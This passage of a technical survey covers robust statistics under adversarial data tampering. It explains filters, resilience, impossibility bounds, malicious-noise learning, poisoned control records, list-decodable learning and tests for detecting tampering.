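To set the filter's threshold, the learner must know something about how widely genuine data spread. If it knows only an upper bound on the variance, the error is of order √ε. If it knows that the source is Gaussian with variance exactly 1 in every direction, it can set the threshold much closer to 1.

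*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes an implementation that sets the threshold at 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or about 1.14 for ε = 0.01. At that threshold, planted points can shift the average by only about 0.04, compared with 0.10 at a threshold of 2.

A threshold this tight requires far more data. In a clean Gaussian file, the greatest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))², because with so many directions, some will show a large spread by chance. With a million points this is 1.21, so a filter with a threshold of 1.14 would start deleting points from an untampered file. The theory requires on the order of d/ε² points, which is 100 million here.

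Anderson and Phillips tested what happens with much less data, including fewer points than dimensions. Adding a term of size √(d/n) to the threshold largely solved the problem. With that correction, several methods had nearly as little error as an average of the genuine points alone. Scoring points on all high-variance directions at once worked best, as long as the genuine data were roughly Gaussian. The methods also improved on the plain average for lists of numbers that language models compute from text, which don't follow a Gaussian distribution. An adversary who only deleted genuine points caused a small error that no method could easily avoid.

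The guarantee also holds only if the tampered share ε is small enough. The simple proof in the University of Washington notes no longer works once ε exceeds about 0.134. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) study methods that gradually adjust all the weights to reduce the greatest variance. They prove that these methods work if the share of data they may discard, which must be slightly larger than ε, is below one third. Above one third, such a method can stop at weights arbitrarily far from the best ones. For Gaussian data, adapted versions of the filter work for any ε below one half.

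### Resilience

The filter relies on variance, which is a convenient sign of a more general property called resilience. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) define a set of points as (σ, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has an average within σ of μ. This means that deleting a few points cannot move the average far.

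People's heights are resilient. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, dropping the tallest 1% lowers the average by about 0.19 centimetres. Wealth is much less resilient, since the richest 1% may own a large part of the total.

Resilience is enough for robust estimation when ε is below one half. Suppose the genuine points that survive the tampering, a share 1 − ε of the file, are (σ, ε/(1 − ε))-resilient. The learner finds any set of (1 − ε)n points with the same property and returns its centre. This set may differ from the genuine one, but the two share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. That overlap is a large enough part of each set for resilience to apply, so its average is within σ of both centres, and the centres are within 2σ of each other. For the heights with ε = 0.01, the estimate is off by at most about 0.4 centimetres.

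The chosen set may contain many planted points, but they do little harm because deleting them would hardly change the set's average. An adversary who wants a large effect has to use points that don't fit into a resilient set.

If the variance of a set of points is at most σ₀² in every direction, the set is resilient: deleting a share ε of the points moves the average by at most about σ₀√ε. Steinhardt and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If deleting any half of the points moves the average by at most σ, then at least half of the points form a core whose variance in every direction is at most a constant times σ², where the constant doesn't depend on the dimension. They also apply resilience to problems other than estimating averages, such as finding a community in a network when an adversary may choose all the links among the people outside it.

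To check resilience directly, the learner would have to examine an enormous number of subsets. Practical filters use the greatest variance instead because finding it takes only one eigenvector computation. But variance is a cruder measure. For sources with bounded fourth moments, a stricter limit on extreme values than bounded variance, resilience gives an error of order ε^(3/4), compared with √ε for bounded variance. At ε = 0.01, these are about 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constants. When the covariance is unknown, filtering methods achieve only the larger error. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence from complexity theory that no efficient method can do better in general, but the University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025) lists proving this as an unsolved problem.

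## Two explanations of the same data: the impossibility results of robust statistics

When the learner knows only a bound on the variance, the filter leaves an error of order √ε. A better algorithm might reduce the constant, but none can improve on the order. The proof describes two possible worlds in which the learner receives the same data but the right answers differ, so no algorithm can be right in both.

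### The two-worlds proof

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. In world A the true average is 170.00 centimetres, and an adversary has changed some entries in a file of a million heights. In world B the true average is 170.17 centimetres, and nobody has touched the file. Suppose also that the changes in world A give the file the same distribution as an untouched file in world B.

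The learner's only input is the file, so its answers have the same distribution in both worlds. The best compromise is 170.085, which is wrong by 0.085 in either world. Any other answer is further from one of the two averages. In general, if the right answers are a distance Δ apart, every answer is at least Δ/2 from one of them. Answering at random doesn't help, because the chances of an error of Δ/2 or more in world A and in world B add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half.

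Statisticians call this Le Cam's two-point method. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) applies it in the same form, with two tampered distributions whose total variation distance is zero.

The adversary in world A can produce such a file with a coupling of the two bell curves, which keeps most heights as they are and replaces a few of the shorter ones with taller ones. The distance between the curves is 0.0097, so this takes about 9,700 changes, give or take a hundred. With ε = 0.01, the adversary may change 10,000 heights, which is enough for more than 99.9% of files.

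The harmless attack also depends on identical distributions. A blindly shuffled file has the same distribution as a clean file from the same source, so the right answer is the same for both. In world A, the tampered file has the same distribution as a clean file from a different source, and the learner's answer gets worse. In both cases, a detector flags tampered files no more often than clean ones.

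This limits the minor-or-detectable guarantee. Suppose a learner has this guarantee with an error bound ρ smaller than Δ/2. In world B it returns a result without an alarm with probability at least 1 − α, so it does the same in world A. Each of those results is wrong by more than ρ in at least one of the worlds. The guarantee allows such failures with probability at most δ in each world, so 2δ must be at least 1 − α. With a false alarm rate of 1%, δ would have to be at least 49.5%. The error that counts as "minor" therefore has a lower limit, which depends on which pairs of worlds the guarantee has to cover.

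### How high the floor is

The error that a method can guarantee depends on the family of sources that the data might come from, such as all bell curves with variance 1. No method can guarantee an error below half the largest gap between the right answers for two sources in the family whose total variation distance is at most ε. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, call this largest gap the modulus of continuity, following work by Donoho and Liu in the 1980s.

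Two bell curves with variance 1 and averages Δ apart cross halfway between the averages. The event that separates them best is landing to the left of the crossing. The probabilities of this event under the two curves differ by 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. For small Δ the difference is about 0.4Δ, so a difference of 0.01 means the averages are about 0.025 apart. This is still true with 10,000 coordinates, because two such sources differ only along the line through their averages.

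The gap is much larger if the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1. Bahng and Zhang compare a source that always produces 0 with one that produces 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0.01, the second source produces 10 about once in a hundred draws. Its average is 0.1, its variance is 0.99, and its distance from the constant source is exactly 0.01. A learner who receives a million zeros can't tell whether the source is constant or an adversary has erased about 10,000 tens.

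Putting the rare values on opposite sides doubles the gap between the averages. If one source produces −10.05 in 1% of draws, the other produces +10.05 in 1% of draws, and both produce zero otherwise, then both have variance 1 and their averages are 0.20 apart. The fundamental lemma behind the filter bounds this difference by 2√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is also 0.20 when ε is 1%. So the lemma's bound can't be improved, and the filter comes within a constant factor of the best possible error.

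| What the learner knows about the source | Largest gap at ε = 1% | Largest gap at ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with variance 1 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Variance at most 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Nothing | unlimited | unlimited |

Reducing the tampered share a hundredfold therefore reduces the gap a hundredfold for bell curves, but only tenfold when the learner has just a variance bound.

Sub-Gaussian sources, whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, fall in between. Cutting the top 1% off a bell curve gives another sub-Gaussian source at a distance ε of 0.01 and lowers the average by 0.027, or 2.7 times ε. Cutting off only the top millionth lowers it by about five times ε. Zhu and colleagues give the floor for this family as order ε√log(1/ε), which includes a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. For exact bell curves the factor stays at 2.5, because a bell curve with its top cut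 off is no longer an exact bell curve.

Without any assumptions, the gap has no limit. Suppose a file lists the wealth of a million people, and everyone in it owns 100,000 dollars. The file may be accurate, or 1% of the people may own a billion dollars each and an adversary rewrote their entries, in which case the true average is about 10 million dollars. Replacing the billion with a larger number can make the gap arbitrarily large, because changing even a few entries can move an average by any amount. By contrast, tampering with 1% of the entries could change the share of people who own more than a million dollars by at most one percentage point, whatever the source.

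### What the best methods achieve

In the examples so far, the adversary tampers in only one world. If it may tamper in both, it can make the two files match by moving each halfway toward the other, so the learner cannot distinguish sources up to 2ε apart. For bell curves at ε = 0.01, this raises the gap to 0.050 and the unavoidable error from 0.0125 to 0.025, which is about 0.18 centimetres for the heights.

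In one dimension, the median reaches this limit exactly, given enough data. An adversary can shift the median most by moving 1% of the entries from below the middle to above it. The median then lies at the point with 51% of the original bell curve's probability below it, which is 0.025 above the true average.

Zhu and colleagues describe a method that works for any family. The learner finds the source in the family closest to the tampered distribution and returns the right answer for that source. The true source is within ε of the tampered distribution, so the chosen one is too, and the two are at most 2ε apart. The error is therefore at most the largest gap between the right answers for any two sources in the family that are within 2ε of each other, which is twice the unavoidable error.

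This argument treats the tampered distribution as known, but a learner has only a finite sample. A sample of n points is at total variation distance 1 from every continuous source, because a continuous source gives those exact points probability zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a coarser distance, which compares only events of the form "the point lies beyond t in direction v". For data with d coordinates, the sample and its source differ by about √(d/n) in this distance, and the worst-case gap remains bounded. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the closest source is easy to compute in many dimensions.

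*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a general formula for the best achievable error, which combines the error that chance would cause in clean data with the modulus of continuity. More data reduces the error from chance but not the modulus. So if a constant share of the data is contaminated, a learner cannot get arbitrarily close to the truth no matter how much data it collects, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes.

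### Huber's model and the limit at one half

The mathematical study of such floors goes back to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992). The paper studies how to estimate the centre of a contaminated bell curve and finds that the most robust estimators lie between the average and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of robust statistics because it gave the first general mathematical definitions of a model that is only approximately right.

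In Huber's contamination model, every example is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the genuine source and Q can be anything. The adversary chooses Q but can't pick genuine examples to remove. Two sources P and P′ can lead to the same mixture if their distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.01 this allows bell curves 0.0253 apart, so the unavoidable error is 0.0127, about half of what an adversary who also removes genuine examples can cause. The weaker adversary doesn't remove the floor.

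The floor rises with ε and grows without bound as ε reaches one half, because 2ε is then 1 and every pair of sources is within that distance. Peng and Neykov (2026) trace the history of this limit in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*. In 1971, Hampel formally defined the breakdown point, the tampered share at which an estimator can fail completely. Work from 1982 identified one half as the natural limit for estimating a centre.

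The unavoidable error grows slowly as ε approaches one half. With unlimited data from a one-dimensional bell curve, it is 0.67 standard deviations at ε = 25%, 2.3 at 49% and 3.7 at 49.99%. Peng and Neykov prove that the same slow growth holds in any number of dimensions, with a squared error of order ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)) for variance 1.

They also show that tampering reduces the amount of useful data. If the adversary may change k of N examples, the learner can do little better than with N − 2k clean ones. In their proof, the adversary leaves N − 2k genuine examples alone and picks a rival average at random from those that these examples still make plausible. It then replaces k of the other 2k examples with draws from a source that has the rival average. Those 2k examples now support both averages equally, so only the first N − 2k help the learner. With a million examples, 10,000 coordinates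 and a tampered share of 49%, only 20,000 useful examples remain, and the error from chance rises from 0.1 to about 0.7, ignoring constants.

### The same limit for classification

The two-worlds proof works for classifiers as well as for estimates of an average. The standard setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) traces it to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. The learner is given a class of possible rules and examples labelled by one of them. With high probability, it must find a rule that is rarely wrong on new examples, whatever distribution the examples have.

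Valiant soon added an adversary. Under malicious noise, the adversary controls each example independently with probability ε and may replace both the example and its label. Kearns and Li proved a limit on how much malicious noise learners can tolerate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a version of their proof that needs only two kinds of example.

Suppose a mail filter receives newsletters and, with probability r, invoices. Rule A accepts both, while rule B accepts newsletters but marks invoices as spam. Whenever the adversary gets an example, it becomes an invoice with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees:

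- newsletters, correctly labelled, with probability (1 − ε)(1 − r);
- invoices with the right label, with probability (1 − ε)r;
- invoices with the wrong label, with probability ε.

If r = ε/(1 − ε), right and wrong labels on invoices are equally common, and the data have the same distribution under both rules. However the learner labels invoices, it is wrong under one of the two rules, and its error there is r, which is 1.01% at ε = 1%. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below r when the rate of malicious noise is r/(1 + r) or more.

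A learner that picks the rule disagreeing with the fewest labels matches this limit if the class of rules isn't too rich and there is enough data. The true rule disagrees only with tampered examples, which make up a share ε of the total, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most that share. Even if all its disagreements fall on genuine examples, it is wrong on at most ε/(1 − ε) of them. Finding this rule can be computationally infeasible, though. Diochnos gives the example of rules that require several features to be present at once.

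This proof works because the adversary can choose the examples as well as their labels. If it could change only the labels of randomly selected examples, about 99% of the labels on invoices would still be correct at ε = 1%, however rare invoices were. Diochnos shows that learning is then possible at noise rates arbitrarily close to one half.

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) studies the opposite restriction, under which the adversary may choose examples but must label them correctly. If chance decides which examples the adversary can replace, and some rule in the class is perfect, learning remains possible essentially whenever it is possible without tampering. If the adversary sees the genuine examples first and then picks which ones to replace, learning may become impossible. For example, if invoices made up less than 1% of the mail, an adversary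 able to replace 1% of the examples could swap every invoice for a correctly labelled newsletter, leaving a correctly labelled file with no invoices to learn from.

### Sensor records with no cap on tampering

All these floors depend on a cap on the tampered share. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) removes the cap for part of the data. It studies controllers that steer a machine using stored records of its past inputs and sensor readings, without first building a model of the machine. The input records and some sensors' records are in protected storage, but an adversary may completely rewrite all the others.

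The machine has a state x, such as the position and speed of its parts, which changes from one time step k to the next in response to the input u:

x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Sensor i reads y_i(k) = C_i x(k), where C_i is a row of numbers that specifies how the reading depends on the state. The controller's designer does not know A, B or C.

Their Proposition 1 states that no detector can reliably recognise tampering from the records alone, and the proof constructs two worlds. In one, sensor i has the row C_i, and nobody tampers with its records. In the other, A and B are the same, but sensor i has the row C′_i = C_i + αC_j, where α is a nonzero number (not the false alarm rate) and j is another sensor. The adversary subtracts αy_j from every record of sensor i, so the file contains

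C′_i x(k) − αy_j(k) = C_i x(k) + αC_j x(k) − αC_j x(k) = C_i x(k).

The file therefore contains the same records in the tampered and untampered worlds. For example, suppose a cart is 2 metres from its starting point and moving at 0.5 metres per second. In the untampered world, the sensor measures speed, so the file stores 0.5. In the tampered world, the sensor adds position to speed and reads 2.5, but an adversary subtracts the position and stores 0.5. Because the files are identical, any detector that raises no alarm on the clean file raises none on the tampered one.

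Changing the records of a single sensor is enough, so knowing that the adversary has reached only a few sensors doesn't help. It would help to know what each sensor measures. For example, a designer who knew that sensor i measured only speed could rule out the world in which it measures speed plus position, and could then catch false records if the sensors overlapped enough. Shinohara and colleagues note this contrast with methods that start from a known model.

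The unprotected records add nothing to any worst-case guarantee. Any machine that fits the protected records also fits the full set, because the adversary could have caused any difference between the unprotected records and that machine's true readings. A designer who wants the best worst-case performance can therefore ignore the unprotected records. Outside the worst case, they may well be genuine and useful.

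The problem is worst for safety limits. Suppose the reading of an unprotected sensor must stay within a fixed range. Shinohara and colleagues choose a large enough α to construct a machine that fits all the records but violates the limit. This works if sensor j is protected and its reading isn't zero at the moment of the violation. They recommend protecting the records of every sensor that has a hard safety limit.

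The way out is fresh data. Their controller, Secure DeePC, assumes that measurements taken while the machine runs are clean, even those from sensors with unprotected records. It works as follows:

1. At first the controller uses only the protected records, and adds a small random signal to the inputs so that the machine's responses become informative.
2. Once the inputs have varied enough, it learns a formula from the live measurements. The formula gives the readings of the other sensors from recent inputs and recent readings of the protected sensors.
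3. It applies the formula to the old protected records and recovers what the tampered records should have contained. The difference between the two is the attack.
4. From then on it uses the repaired records for all sensors and enforces all the limits.

The formula exists if the protected sensors are enough to determine the machine's state, because the state determines every other reading. Recovering the attack doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which concerns detectors that see only the stored records.

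Shinohara and colleagues simulated a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. The adversary subtracted the cart's position from its speed records, as in the example above. In all 20 trials, a standard controller that used the tampered records became unstable. A controller that used only the protected records followed its target well but broke the speed limit because it didn't account for speed. Secure DeePC broke the limit slightly at the start and then stayed within it. By their formula, running the random signal for 39 time steps, or about four seconds, is enough.

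The exact repair fails if the machine's measurements are noisy or if the adversary can also falsify the live measurements. Shinohara and colleagues leave both cases for future work.

### When most of the data are bad

Live measurements are a form of trusted data, and trusted data also help an ordinary learner when more than half of its examples are bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) starts with a learner that has no trusted data. It can't give one reliable answer, but it can give a short list of answers with at least one close to the truth, which is called list-decodable learning.

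Suppose 10% of the points are genuine. The adversary can arrange the remaining 90% in nine clusters that look just like the cluster of genuine points but have different averages. No method can identify the genuine cluster, but a list of all ten averages includes the right one. The adversary can't add many more convincing clusters, because each would need about as many points as the genuine one. Planted points that fit no large cluster stand out, and those close to the genuine cluster can shift its average only a little.

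Charikar and colleagues turn this idea into an efficient algorithm. If the genuine share is g and the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the algorithm returns a number of candidates of order 1/g, and with high probability at least one of them is within order

σ√(log(2/g)/g)

of the true average. With g = 10% this is about 5.5σ, times an unspecified constant. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the error, though the method needs at least d/g points, or 100,000 when d is 10,000. When at least 51% of the points are genuine, a single candidate is enough.

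In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few checked examples that certainly come from the genuine source. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m checked examples. Bahng and Zhang note that even one can be enough, although a single example gives a very poor estimate on its own.

Suppose again that the points have 10,000 coordinates with variance 1, so a checked point is about 100 from the true average. Suppose also that one candidate is 5 from the true average and another is 50. The squared distance from the checked point to a candidate is about 10,000 plus the square of the candidate's distance from the true average, which gives roughly 10,025 for the good candidate and 12,500 for the bad one. Chance moves the 10,000 up or down, but by the same amount for both. The remaining chance variation is about 10 for the good candidate and 100 for the bad one, far too little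 to reverse their order. The untrusted data therefore narrow the possibilities to a few candidates, and the right one can be chosen by its distance to the checked point.

Conversely, if a method works with k checked examples, a learner with no checked examples can run it on many random groups of k untrusted examples and list all the results. If 10% of the data is genuine and k = 2, about one pair in a hundred is entirely genuine, so a few hundred pairs will very probably include one.

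These results are strongest for estimating averages and finding clusters. The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues also covers separating two classes with a straight boundary, but its error bound there is so loose that a classifier that ignores its input meets it.

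## Testing whether tampering took place: changes hidden in sampling noise

An auditor may only need to find out whether someone has changed the data, not to produce an accurate estimate or a good classifier. Chance limits how reliably the auditor can tell, because a small shift in one direction looks like random variation.

### Ten thousand coin tosses

Suppose an auditor receives a record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The auditor suspects that someone has turned tails into heads and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, so the auditor raises an alarm at 5,083 heads or more.

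If an adversary turns 50 randomly chosen tails into heads, the estimated chance of heads rises by 0.005, and the alarm goes off about 26% of the time. If the adversary turns 200, the estimate rises by 0.02, and the alarm goes off about 99% of the time. No other test with the same false alarm rate does better against this adversary, because the altered positions are random and only the number of heads carries information.

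In general, turning k tails into heads moves the count by k, while chance moves it by about √n/2. The shift is therefore 2k/√n standard deviations. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022), which studies tampering hidden by noise that a system adds for privacy, gives a formula for the shift at which the best one-sided test reaches a given detection rate:

shift = (Q⁻¹(false alarm rate) − Q⁻¹(detection rate)) × standard deviation.

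Q⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. For rates of 5% and 99%, the shift is 3.97 standard deviations, or 199 tosses.

The boundary therefore lies near √n changes, which is 100 in this example, and it grows more slowly than the file. With a million tosses, one standard deviation is 500 tosses, so an adversary facing the same 26% chance of detection can alter only 0.05% of the file instead of 0.5%, which moves the estimate by only 0.0005. Tampering that stays hidden moves the estimate by about as much as chance does, but its effect doesn't average out over many files. If the adversary adds 50 heads to each of a hundred files, the total is 5,000 too high, which is ten standard deviations of the total.

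These results depend on knowing that the coin is fair. If its bias is unknown, 5,200 heads may be the work of an adversary or the ordinary result of a 52% coin, which is the two-worlds problem again. Trusted data would help. The auditor could compare the number of heads with that in a second record of 10,000 tosses of the same coin, known to be clean. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 71, so the auditor would detect 200 changes about 88% of the time.

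The same boundary appears when an auditor has to decide which of two fully known sources produced the data. Vallinayagam and colleagues explain that the number of examples needed is then proportional to 1/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all outcomes x. For a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + b, H² is about b². Distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 52% of the time, with error probabilities that add up to 10%, takes about 6,800 tosses. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 27,000.

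### Many changes that cancel out

The √n boundary applies to changes that all shift the data in the same direction. An adversary who balances changes in opposite directions can alter far more of the data without being detected.

Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studied an adversary who sees n draws from a standard bell curve and may move each one up or down by a fixed amount a, or leave it alone. The adversary has to alter at least a certain share of the draws. If the required share is above a threshold, some test catches every such adversary with error rates as low as one likes, given enough data. If it is below the threshold, the adversary can defeat every test, in the sense that the rates of false alarms and missed attacks add up to nearly 1. The threshold is 1 − G(a), where

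G(a) = (4/π) × (e^(−π²/2a²) − e^(−9π²/2a²)/3 + …).

| Size of each move, in standard deviations | Share the adversary can alter without detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | all but about 3 in a billion |
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 9% |

The test that works above the threshold divides the number line into bins of width a, with one bin centred on zero, and colours them alternately white and black. Moving a draw by a, up or down, always changes its colour. For a = 2, white bins contain 68.5% of clean draws. If the adversary has to alter 80% of the draws, it does best by choosing the 20% it leaves alone from those that are already white. All the others change colour, so the white bins end up with at most about 51.5% of the draws. In a file of 10,000 draws, chance moves this share by only about half a percentage point.

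Below the threshold, the adversary moves draws at random according to a rule that preserves the bell curve. Between any two values a distance *a* apart, draws move in one direction as often as in the other. Only draws within *a*/2 of zero can stay where they are. The new file still consists of independent draws from the same bell curve, so knowing the rule doesn't help the auditor detect the change, and the adversary doesn't need to know which test the auditor will run.

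Like a blind shuffle, this attack is harmless to anyone who wants to learn about the source, even if every number in the file is false. But anyone who relies on a particular entry, such as a patient looking up a test result, gets the wrong number.

The adversary has to see the data to do this. Suppose the file has a million draws and the adversary moves each one up or down by 0.5. An adversary who can see the draws disguises the whole file with a probability of about 99.7%. One who chooses the directions without seeing the draws raises their average square from 1 to 1.25, a shift of more than 170 standard deviations, so anyone who computes the average square will detect it.

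*Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) studies the same question for other kinds of change. If an adversary may add anything to a list of n draws from a standard bell curve, the largest change it can hide has a length of about 2√n, twice the length of the list. It does this by reversing every sign, which gives an equally probable list. If it may change only 100 of 10,000 entries, it can reverse the signs of the 100 largest in absolute value. That moves the list, whose length is about 100, by about 58.

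Mendelson and colleagues conjectured a general formula for the largest change an adversary can hide, based on how well an auditor can detect changes with weighted sums of the entries. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproved it with a version of the colouring test. The test adds up cos(πx/r) over all entries x, and this sum changes sign when every entry moves by r in either direction. As the list grows, the test detects ever smaller moves, while the conjectured threshold stays the same. An auditor who checks only weighted sums can therefore miss tampering that a repeating pattern of bins would reveal.

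### Testing whether an average is zero

Testing can take far less data than estimating when the data has many dimensions. Suppose each example has d coordinates that vary independently with variance 1, and the auditor wants to know whether the true average is zero or at least a distance s from zero. Estimating the average to within s takes about d/s² examples, while the test takes about √d/s².

With 10,000 coordinates and 40,000 clean examples, the computed average is about 0.5 from the true one, which is too inaccurate to locate a true average only 0.1 from zero. But the auditor can work out how much chance adds to the squared length of the computed average. If the true average is zero, the squared length is about 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.0035. A true average at distance 0.1 raises it by 0.01, nearly three standard deviations. The auditor can therefore tell that the true average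 isn't zero without knowing its direction.

Tampering easily defeats this test. An adversary who sees the data can plant points of ordinary length, about 100, in the direction of the others' sum. Four such points among the 40,000 raise the average's squared length by 0.01, as much as a true average at distance 0.1 would. With only about √d/s² examples, a single planted point can be enough, as Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) note in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*.

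They call this adversary adaptive and compare it with an oblivious one, who knows the source and the test but must choose the false points and their positions before the genuine examples are drawn. A direction chosen blindly has a correlation of about 1/√d with the sum of the genuine points, or 1% here, whereas an adaptive adversary can raise the correlation to 1. An oblivious adversary would need about 40 points in one direction to match the effect of the adaptive adversary's four, and that many aligned points are easier to find.

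Better tests than the squared length exist for both adversaries. For a tampered share ε well below s, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the best test against an adaptive adversary needs the larger of

√d/s² and dε²/s⁴

examples. (If ε is larger than s, tampering can hide the difference altogether, because of the estimation floor.) Against an oblivious adversary, it needs the largest of

√d/s², dε³/s⁴, and the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/s^(8/3) and dε/s².

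For 100 million coordinates, a distance of 0.1 and a tampered share of 1%, the formulas give:

| Task | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Testing, clean data | 1 million |
| Testing, oblivious adversary | 4.6 million |
| Testing, adaptive adversary | 100 million |
| Estimating the average to within 0.1 | 10 billion |

If ε and s stay fixed while the number of coordinates d grows, both kinds of tampering eventually make the number of examples needed for testing proportional to d instead of √d. Testing still needs fewer examples than estimating, but only by a fixed factor, which is s²/ε² against the adaptive adversary, or 100 in the example.

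The auditor can lose the benefit of the adversary's blindness when filtering the data. A filter built from all the points may remove genuine ones because of where the planted ones lie, which makes the remaining genuine points depend on the planted ones. The test that Canonne and colleagues designed avoids this by splitting the data at random, choosing the filter's directions from one part, and applying them to the other with limits so loose that they almost never remove a genuine point.

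The result suggests keeping data secret as a partial defence against poisoning, but for this problem secrecy may bring little practical benefit. The test for oblivious adversaries includes a filtering step that nobody knows how to run quickly. The paper also gives an efficient test that needs about as many examples as the best possible test against an adaptive adversary, and strong evidence that no efficient test can do better, even against an oblivious adversary.

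### How much seeing the data is worth

For many other tasks, including estimating an average, the two adversaries are about equally powerful. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2025) proved a general version of this. Any method that works on n examples against an oblivious adversary can be made to work against the corresponding adaptive one. The defender collects a larger sample, the adversary tampers with it, and the method runs on n examples picked from it at random. The adversary sees the larger sample but cannot tell which examples the method will use.

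The equivalence allows a polynomial increase in the number of examples, so it doesn't contradict the gap in mean testing. With suitable settings, a test that needs n examples against an oblivious adversary needs about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one, for instance 100 million instead of one million. Blanc and Valiant cite this gap as evidence that their method can't avoid a polynomial increase. Their proof allows a much larger increase, of order n⁴ times the square of a logarithm. For n = 1,000,000 that is at least 10²⁴ examples, so the theorem shows only what is possible in principle.

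They also describe a simpler task where seeing the data helps the adversary. Someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, puts each one back, and estimates how many tickets the drum contains from the number of matching draws. With 5,000 draws, about 12 pairs will match if the drum contains a million tickets, and about 50 if it contains 250,000. An adversary who sees the draws and may delete 1% of them can remove one from each matching pair, which makes the drum seem to contain far more tickets. An oblivious adversary can't target these pairs because it doesn't know which draws will match.

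Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, found an even wider gap. They construct a family of sources that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds false examples, but not when an adaptive one does, however much data the learner collects. They call the problem somewhat contrived. The result is also compatible with the equivalence, because the logarithm in the sample size depends on how many different values an example can take, and the sources in their construction have no limit on that number.

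At the other extreme, the tester must choose between two fully known sources. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that, up to constants, the number of examples needed against an adaptive adversary who tampers with 1% of the data lies between the numbers needed against oblivious adversaries who tamper with 0.99% and 1.01%. Seeing the data therefore helps an adversary little more than being able to tamper with a slightly larger share of it. For some pairs of sources, however, a small increase in the tampered share ε can multiply the number of examples needed, and a test designed for a slightly smaller ε than the true one can fail completely, with error probabilities that add up to nearly 1 however large the sample is. An auditor who overestimates ε to be safe may therefore have to collect far more data than necessary.

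### Tests that may abstain

An auditor who has to choose between two sources may not care whether someone has tampered with the data, as long as the choice is right. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, allow the test to choose the first source, choose the second, or abstain. They count four kinds of error:

- The data come from the first source and are clean, but the test chooses the second or abstains.
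- The data come from the second source and are clean, but the test chooses the first or abstains.
- The data come from the first source and an adversary is present, and the test chooses the second.
- The data come from the second source and an adversary is present, and the test chooses the first.

When an adversary is present, both a correct choice and an abstention count as success. The test therefore doesn't have to flag an adversary who blindly reorders the examples, which no test can detect, or who makes a few changes that don't affect the choice. This is the minor-or-detectable guarantee for a problem with two possible answers.

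Allowing a test to abstain can reduce errors on tampered data but increase failures on clean data. Suppose a coin has either a 45% or a 55% chance of heads, and an adversary may alter 30 of 1,000 tosses. A test that never abstains and chooses 55% at 500 heads or more misjudges a clean 45% coin only 0.08% of the time, but the adversary can raise that to about 11%. If the test instead abstains when there are 481 to 519 heads, the adversary can make it choose 55% for a 45% coin only 0.6% of the time. But the test now fails on a clean 45% coin 2.6% of the time, nearly always by abstaining.

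Managoli and colleagues work out the best possible trade-offs for large samples, where each error probability shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Their test chooses a source if the observed frequencies are close enough to it, and otherwise abstains. Widening the zone of accepted frequencies around the 45% coin reduces errors on clean data from that coin, but makes it easier for an adversary to push data from the 55% coin into the zone. The two zones can't overlap, which limits their widths. Once the zones are fixed, there is no further trade-off between the two errors under attack.

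They also compare ways of deciding which examples the adversary may replace. If the positions are random, an adversary who sees all the data does no better, in terms of these exponential rates, than one who sees none of it. An adversary who can choose the positions does better than one given the same number of random positions.

Abstaining doesn't count as an error when an adversary is present, so the four errors don't penalise a test that an adversary can easily force to abstain. In the example, changing 30 tails to heads pushes a 45% coin to 481 heads or more about half the time. Managoli and colleagues mention a stricter rule as a possible refinement but don't analyse it. The test would have to choose correctly up to a certain amount of tampering and could abstain only beyond that.

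## Learners that may refuse: accept with a guarantee, or reject

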